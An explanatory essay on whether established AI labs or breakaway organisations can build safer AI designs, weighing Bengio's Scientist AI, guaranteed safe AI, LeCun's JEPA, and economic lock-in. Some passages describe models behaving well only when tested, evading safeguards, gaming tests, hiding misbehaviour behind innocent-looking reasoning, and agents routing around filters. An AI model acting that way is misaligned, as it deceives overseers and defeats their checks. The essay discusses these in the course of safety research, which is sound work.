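# Can established AI labs develop safer kinds of AI, or only the organisations people leave them to found?

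## What is the question, and who gives which answer?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, have put most of their effort into large language models. These are neural networks trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Some researchers believe that other designs would be easier to make safe, and that the companies are too committed to this one to build them. One of these researchers, Yoshua Bengio, won the Turing Award in 2018 for work on deep learning, the method behind all these systems. On October 8, 2026, the online publication Transformer published his letter *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026), which asked people at the companies who put safety first to leave. He addressed it to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on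 his work.

His case is mostly about incentives. He argues that safety work at the companies does too little to slow a dangerous race and sometimes conflicts with the goal of releasing the next model. He grants that chief executives face real constraints from shareholders, the need for profit, and a race in which each American firm believes it must beat the others and China. But he rejects these as justifications, and he does not expect governments to regulate in time. His alternative is LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in Montreal in 2025. It has no shareholders, but he writes that it is short of time and people.

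Bengio also concedes that people who stay have "real reasons to continue", above all access to "vastly more information and resources" than the public has. A well-funded outside lab presumably has more than the public but less than an established lab. Even so, he is admitting that leaving makes it harder to do the work he wants people to do.

### What counts as a different design

An incumbent lab is an established developer with leading models, large revenue or a rich parent company. A spinout is a new organisation whose founders left an existing one in the same field. Anthropic began as a spinout from OpenAI and had become an incumbent by 2026.

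Established labs mostly improve their systems by scaling, which means giving the same recipe more computing power, more data and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that the "scaling laws" linking computing power to general ability now have over a decade of evidence behind them. The best-known laws describe how a model's prediction error falls as computing power grows, and the link to general ability is a looser observation. Still, a firm that trusts these laws can roughly predict what its next billion dollars will buy, which nobody can do for an untested design.

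A paradigm is the whole recipe for an AI system, and its three parts can vary separately. The architecture is the structure of the network. Nearly all large language models use the transformer, in which the network weighs the pieces of a text against one another. The training objective is the quantity that training is meant to raise or lower, such as the error in predicting the next word. The role is the job the finished system does. An agent chooses actions to bring about some result, whereas a predictor only estimates what is true or what will happen.

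Diffusion language models show how a design can keep the transformer and still break with the paradigm. The usual large language model is autoregressive, meaning, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets out, that it predicts one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) from all the tokens before it. For a text of $L$ tokens, training minimises

$$-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i})$$

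where $x^{<i}$ stands for the tokens before position $i$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the network, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the token that really came next. The higher that probability, the smaller the loss.

A masked diffusion model learns to fill in gaps instead. Training picks a noise level $t$ between 0 and 1 at random and hides each token with probability $t$, which leaves a damaged text $x_t$. The network then guesses every hidden token from whatever remains on either side of it. In *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) the quantity to minimise is, in slightly simplified notation,

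$$-\mathbb{E}\left(\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{hidden}}\log p_\theta(x^i \mid x_t)\right)$$

with the average taken over texts, noise levels and choices of what to hide. The noise hides $tL$ tokens on average, so dividing by $t$ stops the heavily damaged texts from dominating. To write something new, the model starts from a text that is all gaps and fills them in over several rounds.

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters on what they call a "vanilla Transformer". It roughly matched LLaMA3 8B, a Meta model of the same size, at learning from examples in its prompt. It also beat OpenAI's GPT-4o at completing poems in reverse, a task that left-to-right models tend to struggle with. At that size, then, a lab can change the training objective and keep the architecture without losing much ability. But the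 model is not obviously safer, because it still learns to reproduce human text, and departing from the standard method is not in itself evidence of safety.

Safety arguments tend to depend on the role the AI plays. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a system that honestly predicts what agents will do from an agent that makes predictions in order to influence outcomes. Its proposed system, Scientist AI, is meant only to predict honestly. This changes the objective as well as the role, but the architecture can stay the same. Wiblin's *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026) lists transformers, the standard training algorithm and much of the usual data among the things Scientist AI could reuse. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) likewise classes the proposal as a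 neural-network approach that departs from the standard training recipe.

How hard an incumbent would find a new design depends partly on whether it changes the AI's architecture, objective or role. A new architecture might leave a lab with code and know-how that no longer fit. A new objective leaves most of that useful. A new role is commercially awkward because the labs want to sell agents. "That's where they can make the fast buck", Bengio said at Davos in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). He now thinks developers could build capable agents on top of an honest predictor, which would reduce this commercial conflict if he is right.

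### Exploring a design and adopting it

For an established lab, "developing" safer AI can mean either exploring a design by paying for research on it or adopting the design by building its main products on it. These two activities have very different costs.

Bengio estimated the costs in an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. For a proof of concept, he wants to train small models from scratch, with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and retrain larger existing ones with his objective. He thought hundreds of millions of dollars would be enough for that, but that a full-scale model trained from scratch would cost billions. According to him, retraining an existing model loses the mathematical guarantee, so a firm that only retrained a model might measure an improvement in honesty but would have no proof of it.

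The question in the title splits into three: whether an established lab can explore a safer design, whether it can adopt one, and whether a spinout founded by people who left can do either better. The answers could easily differ. A rich lab might fund a dozen unusual projects without ever using one in its main product, and a spinout wholly committed to an unusual design might never have the money to train it at full size.

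*Pathways to AGI* (2026) offers some evidence that commercial fit matters a great deal to alternative AI projects. It finds that they succeeded when they could align with a commercial opportunity, and stalled when they needed long institutional protection or when feedback came slowly. They failed, or larger players absorbed them, when others could copy what was distinctive about them. This is discouraging for a spinout as a business, but the implication for safety is less clear, because an incumbent that copies a safer design also brings it to everyone who uses its products. Bengio's plan in April depended on something like this. LawZero would supply the proof of concept, and companies, once convinced, would pay for the larger systems. By October he was writing of a plan to secure billions more for the work, so he may now be relying less on companies.

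The choice between established labs and spinouts also leaves out some candidates. LawZero is not a spinout in the strict sense, since Bengio came to it from a university. He wrote in *Introducing LawZero* that he set it up as a nonprofit "to prioritize safety over commercial imperatives". The Scientist AI paper has several co-authors at universities, including Berkeley, Oxford and Charles University in Prague, and the governments of Canada and Germany have promised money. In the April interview, Bengio said he would like a coalition of governments to fund the most advanced systems, because safety is a public good and competition leads firms to cut corners on it. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that 10 or 20 governments acting together could also oppress the rest of the world, or their own citizens.

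People who leave an established lab do not necessarily build AI elsewhere. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates how safe AI companies' systems are. He explained the move in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). Departures like his might make established labs behave better without producing any new design for AI.

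### Locked in, uniquely equipped, or already on the right path

One answer is that established labs are locked in. Because of past investment and present competition, each firm's best choice is to keep developing its current method, even if a different one would be better at equal investment. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the companies could afford to try another method, but competition is so fierce that all their attention goes into small changes to the current one. Wiblin said that if a leading lab moved a fifth of its staff to a different method and it failed, the lab would fall behind its main competitor. He suggested that a firm that is already losing has less to protect and might take the risk. Bengio found this plausible, though neither could name a likely firm.

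The evidence for this view is weaker than its confident tone suggests. Bengio is drawing on private conversations with people at the companies, and he is recruiting for a rival approach. He also offered a second explanation, that the firms did not understand his proposal because he had not yet published the mathematics. The paper came out in July 2026, so this explanation will look weaker the longer the firms go without adopting his proposal. Benton, writing as a recent insider, says that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. That is relevant, but it concerns how much firms spend, and a firm could neglect every kind of safety without being tied to a particular design.

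Others think that only incumbents have the means. Wiblin reports that critics worry frontier abilities advance so fast, and cost so much to match, that Scientist AI could arrive too late to matter. Safety researchers inside the labs also see risks before anyone else, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026. But they wrote that such researchers rely on outside experts to work out what to do about those risks, which is a reason not to leave the work to incumbents alone. Another argument is that incumbents have influence. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, considers that company's strategy deeply flawed but accepts that commercial success helps it to shape policy, and that it has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

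Against this, *A frontier AI company should shut down* points out that many kinds of safety research do not need frontier models, and that researchers can do plenty with existing ones. This seems right for exploring new designs, and the 8-billion-parameter diffusion model gave a new training objective a serious trial at modest size. It applies much less to adoption, because somebody still has to train the new design at full scale and persuade people to use it, and the incumbents currently have most of the computing power and customers.

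Others think developers can make the present paradigm safe, in which case it matters much less who could build an alternative. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. None of these requires a different design. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that Anthropic looks very good if the problems are hard but within reach of its approaches, but that things look "rather grim for everyone" if the problems go well beyond that. The disagreement is about how difficult the technical problem is, which facts about corporate incentives can't settle.

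Bengio's position is more qualified than his public appeals might suggest. In a speech at the UN Security Council in September 2026, he said that the companies admit to catastrophic risks and offer no convincing technical solutions. Yet in April he had said that nobody, himself included, has any guarantee that the current approaches will fail. He wants alternatives because even a 1% chance of catastrophe is unacceptable to him. Wiblin replied that if ordinary methods can cut the risk by 40 percentage points and leave 10%, removing that last 10% is worth only a quarter as much, however strong the guarantee that comes with it. Bengio answered that the approaches are not mutually exclusive, and that trying another one would cost a fraction of what the companies already spend. That answer seems sufficient to justify exploring a new design, but less so to justify adopting one, because a lab that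 rebuilds its main product gives up some of what it could have spent on making the old design safer. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much risk would have remained with the old design.

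## Which alternative designs are said to be safer, and what supports the claim?

Developers of large language models judge safety mainly by testing. They try inputs that might provoke bad behaviour, train the model to respond better, and try again. This can find faults, but it can't show that none remain. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A capable model might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that models have started to do this.

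Three well-known proposals aim for something stronger. Guaranteed safe AI uses a mathematical proof that covers what the system does. Scientist AI relies on a predictor with no goals of its own. Yann LeCun wants to combine a planner that must respect written limits with a learned model of the world, based on his joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA).

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions change its surroundings, and how uncertain those changes are. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the system meets the specification in the modelled world, and produces either a proof that it does or an upper bound on the chance of failure.

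Take a heated water tank that must never go above 80°C. Once a minute, a controller sets the heater to on ($u_k = 1$) or off ($u_k = 0$). Engineers measure the tank and write down a world model:

$$T_{k+1} = T_k + 2u_k - 1 + w_k, \qquad |w_k| \le 0.5$$

$T_k$ is the temperature after $k$ minutes, and $w_k$ stands for everything the engineers can't predict, such as draughts. The water warms by 0.5 to 1.5 degrees a minute when the heater is on, and cools at a rate in the same range when it is off. The specification requires $T_k \le 80$ for every $k$.

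Now suppose a neural network nobody understands runs the heater, but a simple gate turns the heater off whenever the water is above 78 degrees. The verifier checks two cases. If the water is at 78 or below, the heater may be on, and a minute later the temperature is at most $78 + 1.5 = 79.5$. If the water is between 78 and 80, the heater is off, and a minute later the temperature is at most $80 - 0.5 = 79.5$. Water that starts below the limit therefore stays below it, whatever the network does.

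The proof doesn't depend on what the network has learned. Dalrymple and colleagues say more generally that, in their approach, it doesn't matter how a developer produced the AI or whether anyone can interpret it, so long as the verifier approves its output. The AI could be a large language model, so an established lab could adopt this kind of safety without giving up its architecture or training objective, although it would have to limit what the AI may do unchecked.

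But the proof depends on the world model. If the thermometer reads three degrees low, the gate permits heating at a true temperature of 81, and the tank overheats even though every step of the proof is correct. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a system verified over $n$ steps should meet its specification with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For a tank model with a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong each minute, that comes to about 59% over a year of 525,600 minutes. The tank may well be much safer than that, since an error in the model need not cause overheating, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

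Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers and parts of self-driving cars, where they know or control the surroundings. That may be impossible for a system that deals with the public or the whole economy. Engineers could instead specify a range of things people might do and require safety in every case, as the tank model does with draughts. The wider the range, though, the fewer useful actions a verifier can approve. A machine could also learn the model from data, but then the proof is only as good as what the machine learned.

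The specification is probably a bigger problem. A limit of 80 degrees is easy to write down, but nobody has a formal version of "never give harmful advice". Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the recipient, and people disagree about borderline cases. A developer can substitute something measurable, such as the number of complaints, but a system strongly optimised to reduce complaints might learn to discourage people from complaining.

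Language models could help to turn ordinary requirements into formal ones, but the evidence so far is discouraging. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying and enforcing safety for agents built on language models. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. The review rates the certainty of most of the field's main findings as very low, and newer models may translate better. Still, these errors are serious because a translation can be grammatically perfect but mean the wrong thing, and the verifier would then produce a valid proof of a property that nobody wanted.

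Dalrymple and colleagues answer that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should do, if only as a training objective. That seems right, though a certificate of safety may lead people to stop looking for mistakes. Their case is stronger for tasks with short specifications. A DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens, or a chip that provably works only in a permitted place, would be valuable even if nobody ever defines harm.

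The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has tried to put these ideas into practice since 2024 through a programme called Safeguarded AI. The original plan included money for a team to develop specialised AI for the purpose. In November 2025 the programme's director, David Dalrymple, dropped that part because he now expected the leading models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway, as he explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Nora Ammann, director by the time of the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), wrote there that the programme had moved £18 million into tools for modelling and proof. The programme had also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper", but Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on this had become less likely.

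A programme that set out partly to develop specialised AI now makes tools for the AI the established labs already sell. The tools will be open source, and Dalrymple hopes the labs will train their models on them. There is little sign that work on this family of designs, at least, has to happen at a spinout.

Engineers have so far verified mostly software and hardware. In an earlier programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. One of these components was seL4, the small core of an operating system. Such proofs used to take years of expert labour, and AI seems to be greatly reducing the work. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), a specialist in formal methods describes working alone for five weeks with a fleet of AI agents, on ordinary consumer subscriptions.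 The result was a system with a stated grade of verification at every layer, from the application down to a chip design ready for manufacture. The author doesn't claim that other people could do the same.

But proofs that are easier to produce still need a specification. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust depends on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people still have to check. They may be able to do that for a secure network connection, but no one yet knows what they would need to check for a general assistant.

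### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues attribute the danger to implicit agency, their term for goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified. They see two sources of it in current training. A model trained to imitate human text may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. A model rewarded for answers people like learns to choose its words for their effect on people. Scientist AI is an attempt to train a predictor without either influence.

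Software would first label each record in the data as either a fact, such as a measurement or a proven theorem, or a communication act, meaning that somebody said something. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a Flat Earth Society document stating that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The dataset would contain the true statement that the society made this claim in 2025. The claim itself would be a separate statement, and the system has to estimate its probability from everything else it knows. The system can then learn that people say false things without learning to say them itself.

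The training target is a Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities that a reasoner should hold after combining its starting assumptions with the evidence. If $P_0$ stands for the starting assumptions and $D_n$ for a dataset of $n$ records, the ideal answer to a question $y$ in circumstances $x$ is

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

The starting assumptions would favour short explanations over long ones. Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for questions about the whole world, so a neural network $Q$ approximates it. The network can answer directly or use a component called the Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements in plain language. The network then estimates the probability of each statement and combines the results. Similarly, a sketch of a proof can make a conjecture more believable to a mathematician.

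Under a further rule, consequence invariance, training must never favour a predictor because of the effects of its answers. For example, a published forecast that a bank will fail could start a run on the bank and so make itself true. A developer who scored the system on later events would then be rewarding it for causing the failure. In the proposed design, the data stay fixed during training, and anything that happens after deployment can enter only a later dataset, as an ordinary record. The rule also prohibits choosing between versions of the predictor by their effects in use. That could be awkward for a company, because companies normally keep the version that customers respond to best.

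The predictor can also act as a guardrail. Designers choose a harmful event $H$, and the system compares the chance of $H$ if it releases an answer with the chance if it stays silent:

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{withhold}), \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

It withholds the answer if $\Delta$ reaches a threshold $\alpha$. Suppose the predictor estimates a 0.1% chance of harm without the answer and a 1% chance with it. Then $\Delta$ is about 2.3, so a threshold of 1 would block the answer. The same comparison could apply to another system's actions. LawZero intends the predictor to examine what other companies' AI systems are doing and block actions that may cause harm, according to its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

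A guardrail is no use if the predictor behind it hides the harm. The main theorem in the July 2026 paper concerns how likely training is to produce such a predictor. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its use, with the guardrail in place, raises the log-odds of $H$ by more than a chosen tolerance. They sort all possible predictors into bands, so that those in one band have roughly the same training error. Let $R_{\text{shell}}$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's parameters are still random. Let $C_{\text{bad}}$ be the most by which training can multiply the share in any band. Then, at every step of training,

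$$\Pr(\text{the predictor is dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

The share of dangerous predictors in each band during training is at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed that limit either. For example, if at most one random predictor in a trillion were dangerous at any level of error, and training multiplied that share by at most a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one would be at most one in a billion.

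Those numbers are invented, and nobody can directly compute the real ones. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is just algebra if $C_{\text{bad}}$ has a limit, so the safety claim rests on their reasons for thinking that both quantities are small. They think $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, which requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 separate moments with each user. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$.

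That figure is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the errors of neural networks often have a common cause. A predictor that slightly underrates the harm done by flattery could get thousands of these judgements wrong through that bias alone. The paper's appendix allows for something like this. Dangerous predictors may be far less rare if the harmful errors lie along directions in which a predictor can change a lot while its training error stays the same. The reason given for $C_{\text{bad}}$ is that training includes no signal that points towards harm. This is plausible, but a feature that training does reward could still happen to go along with danger.

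Bengio and colleagues also describe an experiment that could test their claim that dangerous predictors are rare. Researchers would train many predictors and search for dangerous ones within a narrow band of training error. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not confirm it. A weaker result does not depend on $C_{\text{bad}}$. With enough computing power, the network approaches the ideal posterior, and if that posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the network becomes safe too. This result does not establish whether the network is safe before that point. It also assumes that the ideal posterior is safe over a whole deployment, even though many individually acceptable answers might add up to harm.

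As of July 2026, Scientist AI consisted of a design and a theorem about it. The paper sets out requirements for the labelling software but no finished algorithm, and it leaves experimental tests of its assumptions to future work. Someone also has to choose $H$, which brings back the specification problem. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition of harm that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think theirs can be less than perfect, partly because designers can write it in ordinary language and the predictor can weigh several readings of it. That makes the specification easier to write than a formula, but a neural network then has to interpret it.

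Critics of goal-free predictors have an old and simple objection, which is that anybody can turn one into an agent. For a goal $G$, a short program can ask the predictor about each available action $a$ and pick

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; Q(G \mid \text{do}(a))$$

where $\text{do}(a)$ means that the program actually performs the action. If it carries out the best action, looks at the result and asks again, the whole system is an agent, however disinterested the predictor inside it may be. The July paper doesn't dispute this. It puts agents built on the predictor outside the scope of its guarantee, and LawZero says that it is now working on such agents.

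The defence is that the goal would sit in ordinary code, where people can read it, and that the guardrail would check each action. That is an improvement over a network with hidden goals. However, the theorem depends on nothing in training searching for the predictor's dangerous errors, and a program that compares thousands of possible actions does search. It will tend to favour actions whose harm the predictor underestimates, because these get past a guardrail that would block them if its estimates were accurate. Showing that such an agent is safe would therefore require a new argument, and the designers of Scientist AI list this as future work.

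Some evidence suggests that blocking actions one at a time is not enough for today's agents. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that carry out transactions with software tools. A filter stopped 94% of their unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and its filter wasn't a Scientist AI. A better predictor might recognise those routes too, but agents would still look for ways around it.

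LawZero also says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This may be true of the predictor's honesty, since the dishonesty that would make it dangerous would also make it less accurate. But it isn't true of the complete system, because each answer the guardrail withholds by mistake makes the system less useful. Withholding an answer can also be dangerous, for example when someone asks whether a patient needs urgent care. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis treats withholding as the cautious choice, and that cases where it isn't need separate analysis.

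### JEPA and planning under constraints

LeCun was for years Meta's chief AI scientist and later founded the company AMI Labs. He thinks that predicting text is the wrong basis for an intelligent system, and that predicting every pixel of a video is wasteful. A JEPA predicts a summary. During training, a network called an encoder turns the visible part of a video into a list of numbers, its representation. A second network, the predictor, then estimates the representation of a part that the training program has hidden. Training reduces the distance between the estimate and the real thing:

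$$\lVert P(E(x)) - \bar{E}(y) \rVert$$

Here $x$ is the visible part, $y$ is the hidden part, $E$ is the encoder, $P$ is the predictor, and $\bar{E}$ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. Without this copy or a similar precaution, the encoder could give every video the same numbers, and the model would predict them perfectly without learning anything about the videos. When a car drives past a row of trees, the model should learn to predict where the car is going and can ignore the movement of each leaf.

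A JEPA doesn't act until someone adds a planner. The predictor first learns to take account of actions, so that it can estimate the state $\hat{s}_k$ that would follow after $k$ of them. The planner then looks for the sequence of actions that solves

$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_T} C(\hat{s}_T) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(\hat{s}_k) \le 0 \ \text{ for every } k$$

The cost $C$ measures how far the final state is from the goal. The function $g$ represents a limit, such as how fast a robot arm may move near a person. The system performs the first action, observes the result and plans again.

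LeCun bases his safety claim on this structure. In a 2022 position paper, he placed the system's basic costs in a fixed module that learning can't change. He has since argued that such a system can only choose actions that satisfy its guardrails, because it computes every action by solving a problem that includes them. Training only makes a language model more likely to behave well, and an unusual prompt can fall outside what the training covered. LeCun's argument is based on how the system works and is not a formal proof. The design partly resembles the water tank, where the gate applies at every step, whatever action the network outputs.

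The main demonstration so far is V-JEPA 2, a video model that Meta released in 2025. Its developers trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). On a standard test, it correctly identified the motion in 77.3% of short clips. On another test, its five guesses about what a person would do next included the right action about 40% of the time. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot video, it could control real robot arms in new places. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that the arms grasped and moved objects while the model planned towards intermediate goals that the researchers supplied.

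The results in *V-JEPA 2* are good evidence that planning in an abstract space can work with very little robot data. They aren't yet evidence of safety, because they cover understanding, prediction and planning, and none of them measures whether a safety constraint holds. Moving objects on a table is also very different from the work that people now give to language-model agents.

The guardrails apply to predicted states, so they can fail when a learned world model predicts wrongly. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many machine-learning methods are prone to being "confidently incorrect in novel situations". They rank world models by how much safety each could provide, and place a trained black-box simulator just above having no world model.

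Planning can make such errors matter more. Suppose a planner considers 1,000 dangerous plans and its world model wrongly passes one in every thousand. On average, one dangerous plan gets through. If that plan is also a shortcut to the goal, the planner will probably choose it because it scores best. An error rate that looks tiny in an ordinary test of prediction can therefore cause regular harm.

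A more specific problem with JEPA is that it gains efficiency by leaving out detail, and a safety rule can use only the detail that the representation keeps. If the encoder has learned to ignore small objects at the edge of the picture, a rule about hands won't protect a child's hand there. Engineers also can't easily write $g$ directly, because the representation is a long list of unlabelled numbers. They would probably have to train another network to recognise "a person is near", and the guardrail would then depend on two learned components.

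Replanning after each action helps because the system can correct small errors before they build up. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend comparing predictions with what happens, and switching to a trusted backup controller when the two diverge. This should catch a model that is becoming inaccurate, but it helps little when the first serious error does irreversible damage. Language models can also be wrong about the world, and unlike LeCun's JEPA design, they have no separate place where an engineer could write a constraint. JEPA makes the constraint explicit, but someone still has to show that the system can tell when it applies.

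### What present models might lose

Many current language models write out their reasoning in ordinary words, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A person or another AI can read this text for signs of bad intentions. An agent that is about to tamper with a test may write down that it plans to. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call this a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The paper's many co-authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and several independent groups. They included Bengio, the best-known advocate of a rival design, who thereby endorsed the claim that current models have this safety advantage.

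When a task is hard enough, a model can't do all the work internally and has to write down intermediate steps to use later, so reading the text should reveal part of the real computation. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) sets out this reasoning and describes two ways the advantage could disappear. Developers might change the rewards used in training, or adopt an architecture with latent reasoning, in which the model passes lists of numbers instead of words from one step to the next.

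The same paper proposes an easy way to notice such a loss. A capable language model grades samples of reasoning for legibility (whether a person could follow them) and coverage (whether they contain the steps needed to reach the answer). A developer could run this check on each new version and see whether the scores fall.

Readable reasoning comes with no proof of safety. A model may not need to write out any steps before taking a harmful action that is easy. A model that is penalised whenever its reasoning looks suspicious might also learn to write innocent-looking reasoning and misbehave anyway. But people can already use this check on the world's most capable systems, whereas the safety claims for Scientist AI and JEPA are about systems that nobody has built at that scale.

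The alternatives would affect this advantage in different ways. A verified gate around a language model leaves the model's written reasoning intact. Scientist AI might improve on it, because the Explainer's statements are in plain language and their probabilities feed directly into the answer. A false explanation should therefore also make the prediction worse. But Bengio and colleagues admit that the network could still hold internal beliefs that never appear as statements. Some researchers instead try to make the network itself readable, for instance with weight-sparse transformers, which have far fewer connections to trace.

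Switching to JEPA would give up more readable reasoning than switching to the other designs. JEPA plans over lists of numbers, so a person could see the proposed actions and their predicted cost, but would need another learned model to turn a predicted state into words or pictures. A lab that replaced its language models with JEPA would lose the written reasoning it already checks, in exchange for guardrails whose reliability remains untested. JEPA would compare more favourably if labs moved their language models to latent reasoning to improve performance, because they would lose the readable text without gaining a place to specify constraints.

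## What ties a large lab to the design it already scales?

Even if one of these designs turned out to be safer, an established lab might have sound reasons to carry on with language models. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, the economist Brian Arthur (1989) found that when technologies improve as more people adopt them, chance events can lock an economy into one that isn't necessarily the best. That technology is then hard to dislodge with ordinary taxes and subsidies.

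### Increasing returns

A technology has increasing returns if each adoption makes it more attractive to the next adopter. For example, users may find faults that the makers then correct, or more workers may learn to operate it. Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), an earlier version of the article, suggests that this is how petrol cars beat steam cars in America. Between 1896 and 1898, one or two petrol models were temporarily better than steam cars. Large manufacturers switched to petrol, and steam could no longer catch up. Arthur thought steam might have been preferable if engineers had developed it properly, though he advised caution about such claims.

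A simple example shows how this works. Design A pays its first adopter 10, and each past adoption adds 1. Design B starts at 12 and improves at the same rate. After $n_A$ adoptions of A and $n_B$ of B, the next adopter can choose between

$$\text{A: } 10 + n_A \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{B: } 12 + n_B$$

B is better by 2 whenever both have the same number of adopters. But suppose five firms adopted A before anyone had invented B. The next firm gets 15 from A and only 12 from B. If firms now adopt B anyway, A stays at 15 and B gradually catches up:

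| Adopter of B | B pays | A would pay | Gain or loss | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 15 | −3 | −3 |
| 2nd | 13 | 15 | −2 | −5 |
| 3rd | 14 | 15 | −1 | −6 |
| 4th | 15 | 15 | 0 | −6 |
| 5th | 16 | 15 | +1 | −5 |
| 6th | 17 | 15 | +2 | −3 |
| 7th | 18 | 15 | +3 | 0 |
| 8th | 19 | 15 | +4 | +4 |

The first three firms to adopt B would lose 3, 2 and 1. No firm that looks only at its own payoff will go first, so they all keep choosing A. A subsidy of 2 for the first adopter would change nothing. Subsidies of slightly more than 3, 2 and 1 would get the first three firms to adopt B, and from the fifth adopter on, firms would choose it without a subsidy. Arthur likewise argues that small subsidies don't revive a technology that has lost, but large ones can drive out the winner.

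Staying with A isn't necessarily a mistake, because the running total compares B with an A that has stopped at 15. If A had kept improving, firms that stayed with it would have received 15, 16, 17 and so on, against 12, 13, 14 from B, which would always be 3 behind. So once A has its lead, switching is better in the long run only if A is running out of improvements or B improves faster.

In Arthur's example of a bad outcome, B improves faster than A. Puffert's encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* reproduces the figures. A is worth 10 to each adopter at first and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. Everyone chooses A, and the first hundred adopters receive a total of 1,450. With B they would have received 1,750. A lot therefore depends on how quickly a safer AI design would improve with investment, and its performance today may be a poor guide to that.

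### What a lab would have to give up

Chips are probably the most familiar tie. In a 2020 essay, *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that ideas in AI often succeed because they suit the available hardware. According to *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), she described this as a selection pressure, in which researchers run more experiments and do more engineering on designs that work well on the chips they have. Most of those chips are graphics processors (GPUs), which are very fast at multiplying large grids of numbers, and most of a transformer's work is this kind of multiplication. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026), which proposes a rival architecture, adds that the speed of GPUs hides how inefficiently transformers learn from data.

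*Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (2025) illustrates how much a design's fit with hardware can matter. A graph neural network passes information along chosen links, such as the bonds between atoms in a molecule. Mathematically, a transformer is a graph neural network that links every part of its input to every other part. It has more links to compute, but ordinary graph neural networks are orders of magnitude slower to train on current hardware because they don't use the large, regular multiplications that GPUs do well.

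Chip designers have in turn adapted to the transformer. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has a "Transformer Engine", and *LENS* (2026) explains that designers may have to add special circuits for two transformer operations that aren't matrix multiplications. Software matters at least as much. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) attributes Nvidia's dominance mainly to CUDA, its mature programming software, and finds that this dominance persists even where competing chips have equal or better specifications. That finding concerns switching chips, but an unfamiliar AI design has a similar handicap, because somebody has to write fast code for it before anyone can compare it fairly. AI agents may now do much of that work, though.

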